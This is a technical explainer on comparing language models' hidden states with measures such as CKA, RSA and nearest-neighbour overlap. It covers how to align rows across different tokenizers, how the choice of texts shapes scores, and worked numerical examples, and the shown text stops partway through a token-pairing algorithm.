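# Comparing language models with different tokenizers, sequence lengths and pooling choices

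## What a similarity score compares, and why rows must match

Before a language model produces any output, it turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. Researchers compare these lists across models to find out whether models that different companies trained on different data organise text in the same way. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) lists several practical uses for such comparisons, including detecting that a developer has illegally reused someone else's model and judging how far a finding about one model applies to others.

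A comparison usually ends in a single similarity score, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Computing the score takes a few lines of code, and most of what can go wrong happens earlier, when someone decides which of the first model's lists to pair with which of the second's.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word or more, which a fixed procedure called the tokenizer produces by splitting the text. Developers derive a tokenizer from a large sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, an algorithm repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together until the list of allowed tokens (the vocabulary) reaches a chosen size. Different samples and methods give different vocabularies, so different tokenizers split the same text in different places.

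In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) counted the tokens in the sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." The tokenizer for Llama 1 and 2 splits it into 18 tokens, Llama 3's into 15, and the one shared by OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 into 16. Token counts vary more for rare words. For example, "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 tokens in Fuyu and 9 in Llama 1 and 2.

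The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, where d is the model's width and is often several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position with information from other positions. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. Most language models use causal attention, which means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole text. In the sentence above, for example, the state at "fox" contains no information about the hedgehog, which comes later.

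### One table for each model

Stacking the hidden states from one layer as rows gives a representation matrix with n rows, one for each item being compared, and d columns. If the items are the tokens of the fox sentence, Llama 2's matrix has 18 rows and Llama 3's has 15.

The standard measures all take two matrices whose rows stand for the same things in the same order. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which made one of these measures popular, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) define the second matrix as coming from "the same n examples" as the first. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explicitly assume that row i of one matrix and row i of the other belong to paired inputs.

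The columns don't have to match, which is what makes this approach attractive. It comes partly from neuroscience, where nobody knows which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a computer model. The review *Representational geometry* explains that researchers can avoid matching neurons with units by measuring the distances between stimuli within each system, then comparing the two tables of distances. The rows, which represent the stimuli, must still match.

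The formulas cannot give a score for matrices with 18 and 15 rows, because the matrix product they require is undefined. Dropping the last three rows of the longer matrix lets the code run, but row 10 may still represent different stretches of text in the two models. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, met the same problem while training a small model to imitate a larger one. They point out that the same position number may refer to different prefixes of the text, since the token boundaries fall at different bytes. This can happen even when the token counts are equal, because two tokenizers can each split a sentence into 16 pieces but place half of the cuts differently.

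Researchers comparing models with different tokenizers have to match the rows themselves, either by finding places in the text where both tokenizers end a token or by reducing each text to one vector, so that each row represents one text.

### Four measures

Take two matrices with matched rows, X with d₁ columns and Y with d₂. Centre them first: from every column, subtract that column's average over the n rows. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) is then

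CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. The product YᵀX multiplies each column of Y with each column of X, row by row, and adds up the results; here row i of one model meets row i of the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that the top of the fraction has a second reading. Take every pair of items, multiply their similarity in the first model (a dot product) by their similarity in the second, and add up over all pairs: the total is the same number. CKA is therefore high when the pairs that one model places in similar directions are also the pairs that the other does. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables of pairwise similarities.

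RSA (representational similarity analysis) is the neuroscientists' version. Write Dᴬᵢⱼ for the distance between items i and j in model A, and list these distances for all n(n−1)/2 pairs. Do the same for model B. Then

RSA(A, B) = the correlation between the list of Dᴬᵢⱼ and the list of Dᴮᵢⱼ, over all i < j.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the list of distances as a record of which distinctions a system emphasizes and which it downplays. Researchers can choose both the distance measure and the correlation used to compare lists. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) use one minus the Pearson correlation as the distance between two states, and compare the lists by Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order.

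Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap throws away more. For each item i, find the set Nᴬ(i) of its k nearest neighbours in model A and the set Nᴮ(i) in model B, count the members they share, and average:

overlap = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)|

Minyoung Huh and colleagues measured the overlap between k nearest neighbours in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. They had found only a very weak trend toward convergence with CKA, and they thought it too strict because it gives the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, as much weight as that of close ones. The order of the k neighbours doesn't affect the overlap. When several items are equally near, the result depends on how the tie is broken, so *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes a fixed tie-breaking rule in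 the definition.

The fourth measure, cosine similarity, takes two vectors u and v with the same number of entries and divides their dot product by the product of their norms: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).

### A calculation by hand

Suppose two models read the same four texts, and each text supplies one row. Model A has width 2 and model B has width 3.

| Text | A | B | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
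| 1 | (6, 3) | (5, 3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 1) | (5, 1, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, −1, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (1, 3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1, −1) |
| 4 | (4, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1, 1) |

The column averages are 5 and 2 for A, and 3, 2 and 1 for B. Subtracting them gives the centred columns. Multiplying B's first centred column by A's first, row by row, and adding the products gives 2·1 + 2·1 + (−2)(−1) + (−2)(−1) = 8. The same calculation gives 4 for the two second columns and 0 for the other four pairs. The top of the fraction is the sum of the squares of these results, 8² + 4² = 80.

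The denominator of CKA is ‖XᵀX‖ times ‖YᵀY‖. The dot products of A's columns with themselves and each other are 4, 4 and zeros, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(16 + 16) = √32. B's are 16, 4, 4 and zeros, so ‖YᵀY‖ = √(256 + 16 + 16) = √288. Their product is 96, so CKA = 80/96, or about 0.83.

The pairing could also shift by one row, as it might after one tokenizer produces an extra token near the start. A's row 1 is then paired with B's row 2, A's row 2 with B's row 3, and so on, with B's row 1 moved to the end. The matrices contain the same numbers as before.

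| Measure | Rows matched | B slipped by one row |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Same formula without centring | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1, ties to the lower row number | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Four rows are too few for a real comparison, and the −1 is an artifact of this toy example, where each model's distances take only two values. But no program would have raised an error on any of these runs, and a score of 0.33 looks like credible evidence that two models differ.

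In the second line, the wrong pairing scores 0.76 without centring, almost as high as the right one. This happens because both models' raw values are well away from zero. Every row shares that offset, so shuffling the rows doesn't change it, but centring removes it.

### What each measure ignores

Two matrices can differ in every entry and still describe the same arrangement of items, so a useful measure has to be unaffected by some differences. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys such measures and groups them by which transformations do not change the score.

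Linear CKA with centring gives the same score if one model's space is rotated (or reflected, or its columns reordered), if all its numbers are multiplied by one positive constant, or if it is translated by adding one fixed vector to every row. Ignoring rotation makes sense for a language model because its states have no natural axes. If one rotated all the states and rotated the weight matrices to match, the model would behave identically.

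Arbitrary linear maps can change a CKA score. In the toy example, multiplying model A's first column by 3 raises its CKA with B from 0.83 to 0.96, even though the change loses no information and can be undone. Some researchers have seen this as a defect, since the model's next layer could undo such a stretch. Kornblith and colleagues respond by proving that any measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score to all full-rank matrices whose width is at least their number of rows. Such a measure could not be used to distinguish between language models several thousand dimensions wide that are run on a few hundred texts. They add that networks trained from different random starting points tend to share their directions of largest variation, so the relative size of directions is information worth keeping. The theorem seems to settle the practical question for small samples,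 but the objection still has some merit when there are many more texts than dimensions.

The changes that leave an RSA score unaffected depend on the distance used. Rotation and translation leave Euclidean distances unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, which preserves their ranks. Wu and Khosla use correlation distance, which subtracts from each state the average of that state's own d numbers. Rotation can change that average, so RSA with this distance is not strictly invariant to rotation. Neighbour overlap also depends on the distance used, but it is unaffected by any distortion that keeps each item's k nearest neighbours the same. All three measures can compare models of different widths, since each first reduces a model to relations among the n items, or can be rewritten to do so.

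Cosine cannot compare vectors from two different models, because it needs vectors of the same length on the same axes. Even when two models have equal width, the seventh coordinate in one has nothing to do with the seventh in the other. Cosine is suited to comparing different inputs to a single model. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, feeds one model the same prompts in English and in another language, averages each prompt's hidden states over its tokens, and takes the cosine of the two averages, which is called mean-pooled cosine.

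*DEPART* (2026), another study of multilingual models, has almost the same task but uses CKA because cosine similarity is not invariant to rotation. Cosine similarity is high when the vectors for a sentence and its translation point in nearly the same direction, whereas CKA is high when the translations are arranged relative to one another as the originals are, even if the two sets lie in different parts of the space. *DEPART* also rejects Procrustes alignment, which rotates one matrix onto the other, because pairing tokens is ill-defined when the tokenisations differ. The same objection applies to CKA, but the study avoids the problem by averaging over each sentence's tokens. This gives one row per sentence, so the rows would match for any of these measures.

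Cosine can also be high just because the vectors share a large common component. Texts 1 and 4 in model A have raw vectors (6, 3) and (4, 1), with a cosine of 0.98. After centring, they are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a cosine of −1. Hidden states in real models tend to share one large common direction, a property called anisotropy. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that plain averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, because a single token near the start dominated the average.

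### Eleven models in 2023

Klabunde and colleagues applied measures of this family to eleven freely available models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama, Falcon, GPT-J and Pythia. The models are now small and old, but the paper still matters because it states which of the measures' assumptions don't hold for language models and shows how little the measures agreed.

The paper names two assumptions. The first is that an input always yields the same representation. Two runs can differ when a model generates text, because it usually samples each token at random and its later states depend on the tokens sampled. The researchers avoided this by feeding in fixed prompts and generating nothing. The second assumption is that rows correspond exactly, which fails when models use different tokenizers. The researchers therefore kept only the last-layer state of each prompt's final token, which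 gave one row per prompt. The end of a text is the only place where every tokenizer must end a token, and under causal attention the state there can draw on everything before it. They also argued that these states have a similar meaning in every model, since each model predicts its next token from them.

The workaround is sound, but it narrows what the comparison covers. One of the two datasets was Winogrande, a commonsense reasoning test in which the model decides which of two names fills a blank. Every Winogrande prompt ended with "Answer: Option", so the states compared were those just before the model predicted a 1 or a 2. Two models might represent the rest of the sentence quite differently, yet those states might show little of the difference.

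The main experiment used four measures. Orthogonal Procrustes and aligned cosine similarity both rotate one model's matrix onto the other's. Procrustes then measures the remaining difference, while aligned cosine similarity averages the cosine between matched rows. The third measure is the difference between the two models' tables of pairwise similarities. The fourth, Jaccard similarity, resembles neighbour overlap but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both models. If each model has 10 neighbours and they share 5, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard score is 0.33. CKA and RSA appear only in an additional experiment that also disregards translation, which gave similar results.

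Each measure ranks the 55 pairs of models from most to least alike. On Winogrande, the average Spearman correlation between the measures' rankings was only 0.35. Falcon stood out as unlike the rest under Procrustes and Jaccard, while GPT-J and OPT stood out more under the other two measures. The average correlation was 0.65 on the second dataset, the programming test HumanEval, for which the researchers added two models specialised in code. All four measures are invariant to the same transformations, rotation and uniform scaling, so different invariances cannot explain the disagreement.

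The choice of texts mattered as much. The average correlation between the results on Winogrande and those on HumanEval was 0.34. By the Procrustes measure, GPT-J looked ordinary on Winogrande but was an outlier on HumanEval. Some of this difference is real, because the models had seen different amounts of code in training. But some may be noise, because both datasets had fewer prompts than the models have dimensions. The researchers warn that measures that fit a rotation can overfit in that case and overstate similarity.

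Newer work makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to noise alone. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models, from GPT-2 variants to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby items. The score was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but fell to about 0.10 when they counted only the closest neighbours. Models can agree on the broad layout but differ in the detail, and a measure that gives the layout more weight will then rank pairs of models differently from one based on neighbours. There is also no outside standard for deciding which ranking is right. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) had to create one for *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 measures. For instance, they trained some models on true labels and others on random ones, then checked whether a measure could tell the groups apart.

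Choosing a formula therefore leaves most of a comparison undecided. Researchers must also choose the texts, which determine the distinctions on which the models can agree or differ, and match positions in one model to positions in the other. They must choose the number of rows too, because raw CKA tends to be high when there are few rows relative to the width. If each row represents a whole text, they must pool the text's hidden states into one vector, by keeping the last state or averaging them all. The length of the texts determines how much context the final state has and how many states are averaged.

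## Choosing the texts

The similarity score between two models can change with the set of texts used to compute it. CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap all compare relations among the texts, so they can only measure how similarly the models represent distinctions present in those texts. If every text is a recipe, the score doesn't measure how similarly the models distinguish recipes from court rulings. If the texts come from all over the web, the score depends mostly on whether both models separate subjects, which almost any trained language model can be expected to do.

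### How two topics can produce a high score

Suppose we run two models on eight short sentences, four about cooking and four about football. Model A encodes each sentence's topic and tense, while Model B encodes its topic and whether it is a question. Both models encode topic with larger numbers than the other feature.

| Sentence | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| She bakes bread. | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Does she bake bread? | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
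| She baked bread. | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Did she bake bread? | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| He scores goals. | (−3, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Does he score goals? | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| He scored goals. | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |
| Did he score goals? | (−3, −1) | (−3, −1) |

Every column already averages zero. Between the models, the dot product of the two topic columns is 72 and the other three pairs of columns give 0, so the CKA numerator is 72² = 5184. Within each model, the dot products are 72, 8 and zeros, so the denominator is 72² + 8² = 5248. CKA is 5184/5248, or 0.99. RSA, with Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation, is 0.76.

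If we keep only the four cooking sentences, the topic column is constant and centring removes it. The remaining columns have a product of 0, so CKA is 0. The same is true for the football sentences. The models' representations share only the topic, yet the full set gives a nearly perfect CKA score.

A difference in topic that is only moderately larger than the other differences can determine almost the entire CKA score. With ±s in the topic column instead of ±3, CKA is s⁴/(s⁴ + 1), which is 0.50 when the topic difference is the same size as the other distinction (s = 1), 0.94 when it is twice as large and 0.99 when it is three times as large.

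Texts can also mislead when two of their properties occur together. If the set contains only statements about cooking and questions about football, a model that encodes only the topic and a model that encodes only the question mark produce the same arrangement, and their CKA is 1. Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that features may occur together in the data even though the models use them to different extents.

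The choice of texts can strongly affect a comparison's results. In the 2023 study of eleven models, results on two test sets were only weakly related. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied whether models with similar states cooperate better in games. They computed CKA for 276 pairings of 23 models on four sets of texts: WikiText for general language, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and TruthfulQA for truthfulness. The scores on GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively poorly, so a study using only GSM8K could have ranked the pairs quite differently from one using only WikiText.

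*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Pairs of models that were very similar or very dissimilar on average had roughly the same similarity score on every dataset, while pairs in the middle varied more. Relative scores carried over between datasets better for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, than for image classifiers. A ranking of model pairs is probably safer to generalise than a score, but much of the evidence for this comes from vision models.

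### Near neighbours in web text

Wu and Khosla focused their study on this dependence on the texts. Half of their 16 models are encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process a text in both directions. The others are two GPT-2 models and six newer models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The researchers took hidden states from the penultimate layer and averaged them over each sentence's tokens.

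Their neighbourhood-weighted RSA keeps the distance ranks that ordinary RSA correlates, but gives each pair a weight Wᵢⱼ:

NW-RSA(A, B) = Σ Wᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ / √(Σ Wᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ² · Σ Wᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ²), over all i < j.

Here uᵢⱼ is the rank of the distance between sentences i and j in model A, minus the weighted average rank, and vᵢⱼ is the same for model B. In the simpler version, the weight is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When k is large enough to include all the other sentences, every weight is 1 and the formula gives ordinary RSA.

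The researchers applied it to 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections, DCLM and FineWeb. The score rose from about 0.10, the figure mentioned earlier, with k = 50 (0.5% of the sentences) to about 0.31 with k = 2,000, still well below the 0.53 over all pairs. Weights that decrease smoothly with distance gave the same pattern.

The score doesn't have to rise with k. Wu and Khosla show this with 20 artificial points in five clusters. When two models have the same cluster positions but the members of each cluster are shuffled, as in the smaller cooking and football example, ordinary RSA is 0.93 and the score for k = 1 is −0.16. When the models have the same arrangement inside each cluster but different cluster positions, ordinary RSA is 0.14 and the local score is 1.00.

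In real data, though, two features of the calculation probably make the drop larger. First, correlations shrink when the values cover a narrow range, as the distances between near neighbours do. Second, a pair counts if it is close in either model, so the selection includes pairs that are close in one model and far apart in the other, which lowers the correlation. The smooth weights avoid the cutoff and still show the gap, so its direction seems right, but the figure of 0.10 is hard to interpret by itself.

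### Sentences that hold one thing fixed

A controlled set of texts holds a chosen property constant. Wu and Khosla had one language model write five collections of sentences and a second model check them. Each collection has 150 groups, each with one anchor sentence and 50 neighbours that share a particular property with it. Wu and Khosla computed RSA among the 50 neighbours, averaged it over the groups, and compared it with RSA across the anchors, which differ in every respect.

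| What the sentences share | What varies | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (anchors) | Everything | 0.48 |
| Task or correct response | Phrasing | 0.52 |
| Meaning | Words and grammar | 0.50 |
| Discourse context | The sentence within it | 0.46 |
| Relations between the entities | Which entities they are | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |

All 50 sentences mean the same thing, so the 0.50 among paraphrases must reflect similarities in how the models represent differences in wording and form.

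The 0.33 is more surprising, because sentences of one grammatical form still differ in subject matter, which should be easy for models to agree on. A plausible explanation is that grammatical form, or something that goes with it such as length, contributes to the agreement on mixed sentences. The result doesn't depend on RSA, because Wu and Khosla repeated the test with Procrustes and with linear predictivity, which fits an unrestricted linear map from one model to the other, and this collection came lowest under all three measures at every depth. It was also the hardest to write, accounting for about 16,000 of the roughly 30,000 sentences that the checks rejected, so its sentences may be less natural than the others.

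Counterfactual RSA gives the two models different texts. Model A reads the original sentences, while model B reads the originals and an altered version of each. The method then correlates

- the distance in A between originals i and j, with
- the distance in B between original i and the altered version of j,

over all i ≠ j. If the alteration barely changes where B places a sentence, the score stays close to ordinary RSA.

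Wu and Khosla used 750 sentence pairs from existing test sets for each kind of alteration. Swapping roles ("The president advised the doctor" becomes "The doctor advised the president"), rearranging an embedded clause, and reversing the order of two sentences each made almost no difference to the score. Changing the logical scope, such as from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18.

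The role swap keeps every word but the scope change doesn't, so the changed words might explain the contrast, rather than models sharing a representation of logic but not of roles. Wu and Khosla point out that the effect of scope is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle of the network, which suggests that the changed words are not the whole explanation. They also accept that an alteration may change several properties at once and that the test does not identify a single cause. In practice, the result for roles means that a high ordinary score on such sentences is not evidence that two models represent who advised whom in the same way.

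Scrambling the text lowers RSA much more than paraphrasing it. Giving one model paraphrases instead of the originals lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44. Giving it the original words in random order lowered RSA to 0.22, and giving it a shuffled list of the content words lowered it to 0.21. In the first layer, scrambled sentences scored nearly as high as intact ones, so the sensitivity to word order develops in later layers.

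In a further experiment, both models were given the same 750 human-written sentences and degraded versions of them. Natural sentences had the highest RSA, and replacing a single word with an invented one lowered it to about 0.48. RSA was 0.38 for shuffled lists of real content words, 0.34 for Jabberwocky, which keeps the grammar but replaces the content words with invented ones, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. The models' representations were therefore fairly similar even for strings with neither meaning nor grammar, perhaps because both models respond alike to spelling or length. On a separate set of human-written materials, the three degraded conditions differed less from one another. All the texts were in English.

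### The same rule in different words

Another way to separate structure from word identity is to keep the structure and replace every word. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, where A and B stand for any two words. They used two vocabularies with no word in common, so the same pattern could appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil".

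They ran one model on both sets of sequences and took the state at the final position of each sequence. The states from each vocabulary form one matrix, and row i follows the same pattern in both matrices. The vocabularies have no words in common, so shared words cannot produce a high CKA. In Qwen3-8B, CKA rose in the middle layers, as did the accuracy of a classifier trained to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested on the other.

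Sequences with no words in common can still share other properties, such as length. The CKA test used three patterns of three words (ABA, ABB and AAB) and three of four words (ABAB, ABBA and ABBB), with 50 sequences for each pattern and vocabulary. If the final states depended only on sequence length, the two matrices would have the same arrangement and CKA would be 1. The classifier test used only four-word patterns, so it gives better evidence that the middle layers represent the rule.

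The design also works with two models, where model A reads one vocabulary and model B reads the other. Their score can then be compared with the score when both read the same vocabulary. A larger drop suggests that the agreement depends more on the words and less on the pattern. All patterns should have the same length, and each word should be a single token under both tokenizers, so that the token counts match.

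### Ordinary, difficult and uninformative texts

Language models agree more on some texts than on others, even without deliberate manipulation. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated the states of many language models into a common space and measured how closely the models agreed on each sentence. The models agreed most on plain descriptions of everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair, and least on technical statements, fragments and web text written for search engines.

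The best single predictor of agreement was how probable the sentence is given the statistics of the language, but its partial correlation was only 0.19. The partial correlation was 0.14 for how easily a reader can picture the content and about 0.04 for word frequency. These effects are small for any one sentence, but they could add up when a researcher compares a score from simple stories with one from biomedical abstracts, because such collections differ in all these respects at once.

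Similarity scores can also vary with the difficulty of benchmark questions. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 models 800 problems, 200 each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. They called a problem hard if at most four models solved it and easy if at least ten did. Using the state at the last input token, they found an average CKA of 0.897 on the 201 hard problems and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584, and a similar gap appeared when they added two models of about 70 billion parameters.

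Usama and Chang suggest that a model spreads its attention more evenly over the input on hard problems, and that this makes its states less specific to that model. In the six models they tested, attention was more evenly spread on problems that fewer models solved, with absolute correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is correlational.

The breakdown by subject complicates the headline:

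| Problems | CKA on hard minus CKA on easy |
|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | +0.110 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.084 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | +0.007 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −0.122 |

The unweighted average of these four gaps is about 0.02, well below the gap of 0.067 for all problems together. Some of the overall gap may therefore come from the mix of benchmarks. The hard and easy sets may contain different shares of each benchmark, and topic differences, such as that between mathematics problems and questions about misconceptions, raise CKA. The finding seems better supported for science and misconceptions than as a general rule about difficulty.

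The effect of difficulty also varied by layer, from none in the early layers to its strongest near the end. In a separate analysis, Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that models encode problems alike but work out answers differently. The drop appears in nearly all pairs, but the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

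In one control, untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 on the same 800 problems, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. A high score on these problems therefore doesn't necessarily reflect anything the models learned.

Texts can also contain too little information to reveal agreement between models. This matters when testing the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that more capable language models come to resemble vision models, where row i is an image for one model and its caption for the other. Later researchers found that the trend disappeared for newer language models on WIT, a set of short, noisy captions from Wikipedia.

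Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested the effect of the captions. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 on 1,024 image-caption pairs at a time, scoring each language model by the overlap between its 10 nearest neighbours and DINOv3's. They then correlated these scores with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on WIT, 0.26 on CC3M, which has short machine-written captions, and 0.66 on DOCCI, which has detailed descriptions written by people.

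Herbst and colleagues had a language model shorten the DOCCI captions to separate the effect of detail from that of length. One original caption describes a black teddy bear's hat, bow, paws and eyes, the objects around it, and the light and shadows in the room. The shortest version, meant to be 10% of the original length, mentions the hat, the bow, the nearby objects and the light, but leaves out the paws, the eyes and the shadows. The correlation was still 0.59 with captions this short, so length alone does not explain the weak trend on the other two sets. They conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative.

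The conclusion is plausible, but 21 models are few for comparing correlations. The usual 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.32 to 0.85, which includes the 0.46 on WIT. The datasets also differ in their images as well as their captions. The shortened captions give a cleaner test because the images stay the same. In that test, the overlap fell as the captions lost detail, while the order of the model pairs stayed largely the same. A difference between a score from detailed captions and one from brief captions can therefore reflect the captions as well as the models.

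### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the claim before computing anything, and name the distinction it concerns. "The models are similar" is too vague to test. "The models represent who did what to whom in a similar way" says which sentences matter.

2. Find texts on which the claim could fail. For roles, a web sample is a poor test, because two models could ignore roles entirely and still agree about topics. A better set combines a few nouns and verbs in every arrangement. Ten nouns and five verbs give 450 sentences of the form "The doctor advised the president", and each sentence has its reversal in the set. Adding passive versions separates role from position, since in "The president was advised by the doctor" the doctor comes last but still does the advising.

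3. Add a broad set, such as sentences from a web collection, with texts of roughly the same length and the same number of them, because raw CKA depends on the number of rows.

4. Check how much of each score comes from the largest groups. For the broad set, compute the score again within each topic, or subtract each topic's average from its rows first. In the cooking and football example this lowers CKA from 0.99 to 0. For the role sentences, subtract the average of each sentence and its reversal, which removes whatever the two have in common and leaves the difference that the swap makes.

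5. Report both scores, with the source of the texts, the rules for selecting them and the number in each group. If the choice of texts changed after the first results came in, report the earlier scores too.

A high broad score with a low controlled score would mean that the models separate subjects in similar ways but roles in different ways. If both scores are high, the claim has passed a test it could have failed. A low broad score with a high controlled score is also possible, as with the artificial clusters that moved while their members kept the same arrangement within each cluster. Averaging the two scores would hide these differences.

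## Pairing tokens when the vocabularies differ

Comparing two models token by token requires a rule for which hidden states to pair and which to leave out. The four main methods are to keep the positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same byte, to match windows of decoded text, to reduce each word to one state, and to keep only tokens whose strings are identical. These methods mostly produce the same pairs on ordinary English text, but they differ on rare words, numbers and non-Latin scripts, and they fail in different ways.

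### One phrase, two tokenizers

This example uses two invented tokenizers to split the phrase "unbelievable results", which is 20 bytes long. The number after each token is the byte at which it ends.

| Tokenizer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | un (2) | believ (8) | able (12) | " results" (20) |
| B | unbel (5) | ievable (12) | " results" (20) | |

Both tokenizers end a token at bytes 12 and 20. These shared boundaries give two rows. The first pairs A's state at "able" with B's state at "ievable", and the second pairs the two states at " results". The states at "un", "believ" and "unbel" have no match, so they are left out.

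### Shared byte boundaries

Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, describe a way to find these places in a single pass. They needed it to train one model to imitate another that has a different tokenizer. For a comparison of hidden states, the steps are:

1. Encode the text in UTF-8, the standard that turns characters into bytes, and run both tokenizers on it.
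2. Record the byte at which each token ends.
3. Start at the first token of each model. If the two tokens end at the same byte, store the pair and move on in both models. If not, move on only in the model whose token ends earlier.
4. Stop when either model runs out of tokens.
5. For each stored pair, put the first model's state in one matrix and the second model's state in the same row of the other.

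In the example, A's first token ends at 2 and B's at 5, so the procedure advances A to "believ", which ends at 8. B's token now ends earlier, so it advances B to "ievable", which ends at 12. It then advances A to "able", which also ends at 12, and stores its first pair. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that earlier work used more complicated algorithms that minimise the number of edits between two token sequences. These are unnecessary when both sequences encode the same bytes.

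The method extends to any number of tokenizers. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) cuts a text into the shortest segments whose boundaries no tokenizer's tokens cross. Each extra tokenizer can remove boundaries but never add one, so a study of ten models will have fewer common rows than a study of two.

### Why the ends have to match

With causal attention, both models have processed only the text "unbelievable" by the end of byte 12. Since the text is the same, any difference between their states at that point comes from the models and their tokenizers.

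Pairing tokens by position number compares the models after they have processed different amounts of text. It would pair model A's "un" with model B's "unbel", "believ" with "ievable", and "able" with " results". In all three pairs, model B has processed more text than model A, and in the last pair it has processed a whole extra word. Pairing identical strings from different places also fails, because the text before them differs. For example, " results" may occur in a sentence about elections and in one about blood tests, and pairing the first occurrence in one model with the second in the other would compare states produced from different contexts.

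Two models with different tokenizers don't get exactly the same information from the same text, an effect called tokenization bias. In an example from Minixhofer and colleagues, a tokenizer splits a text into "Hello" and "Worl". If its vocabulary contains "World", the next letter can't be "d", because the tokenizer would then have produced the longer token. A model can learn to use this hint, which a model that reads single bytes doesn't get. Minixhofer and colleagues estimated the bias for every pair of final tokens and compared the two models' probabilities only on stretches of text where the difference in bias was small. They didn't apply this filter when matching hidden states, so their results don't show how much the bias affects a similarity score.

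The argument is also weaker for encoders such as BERT, in which the state at every position can depend on the whole text. Pairing tokens that end at the same point still matches states from the same place in the text, but those states no longer depend only on the text up to that point.

### Matching windows of decoded text

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, paired tokens by comparing their decoded text instead of their byte positions. They wanted to find features that one model has and another lacks, such as a direction in Qwen3-8B that controls agreement with Chinese government positions. They trained a crosscoder, a network that learns a single set of features and uses it to rebuild the hidden states of both models. Training required 100 million matched pairs of hidden states for each pair of models.

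Their algorithm works through both token lists together:

1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Decode the current token of each model. If the two strings agree, store the pair and move on in both models.
3. If they disagree, add the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, and compare again.
4. When the two windows contain the same text, keep the state at the last token of each and discard the others.
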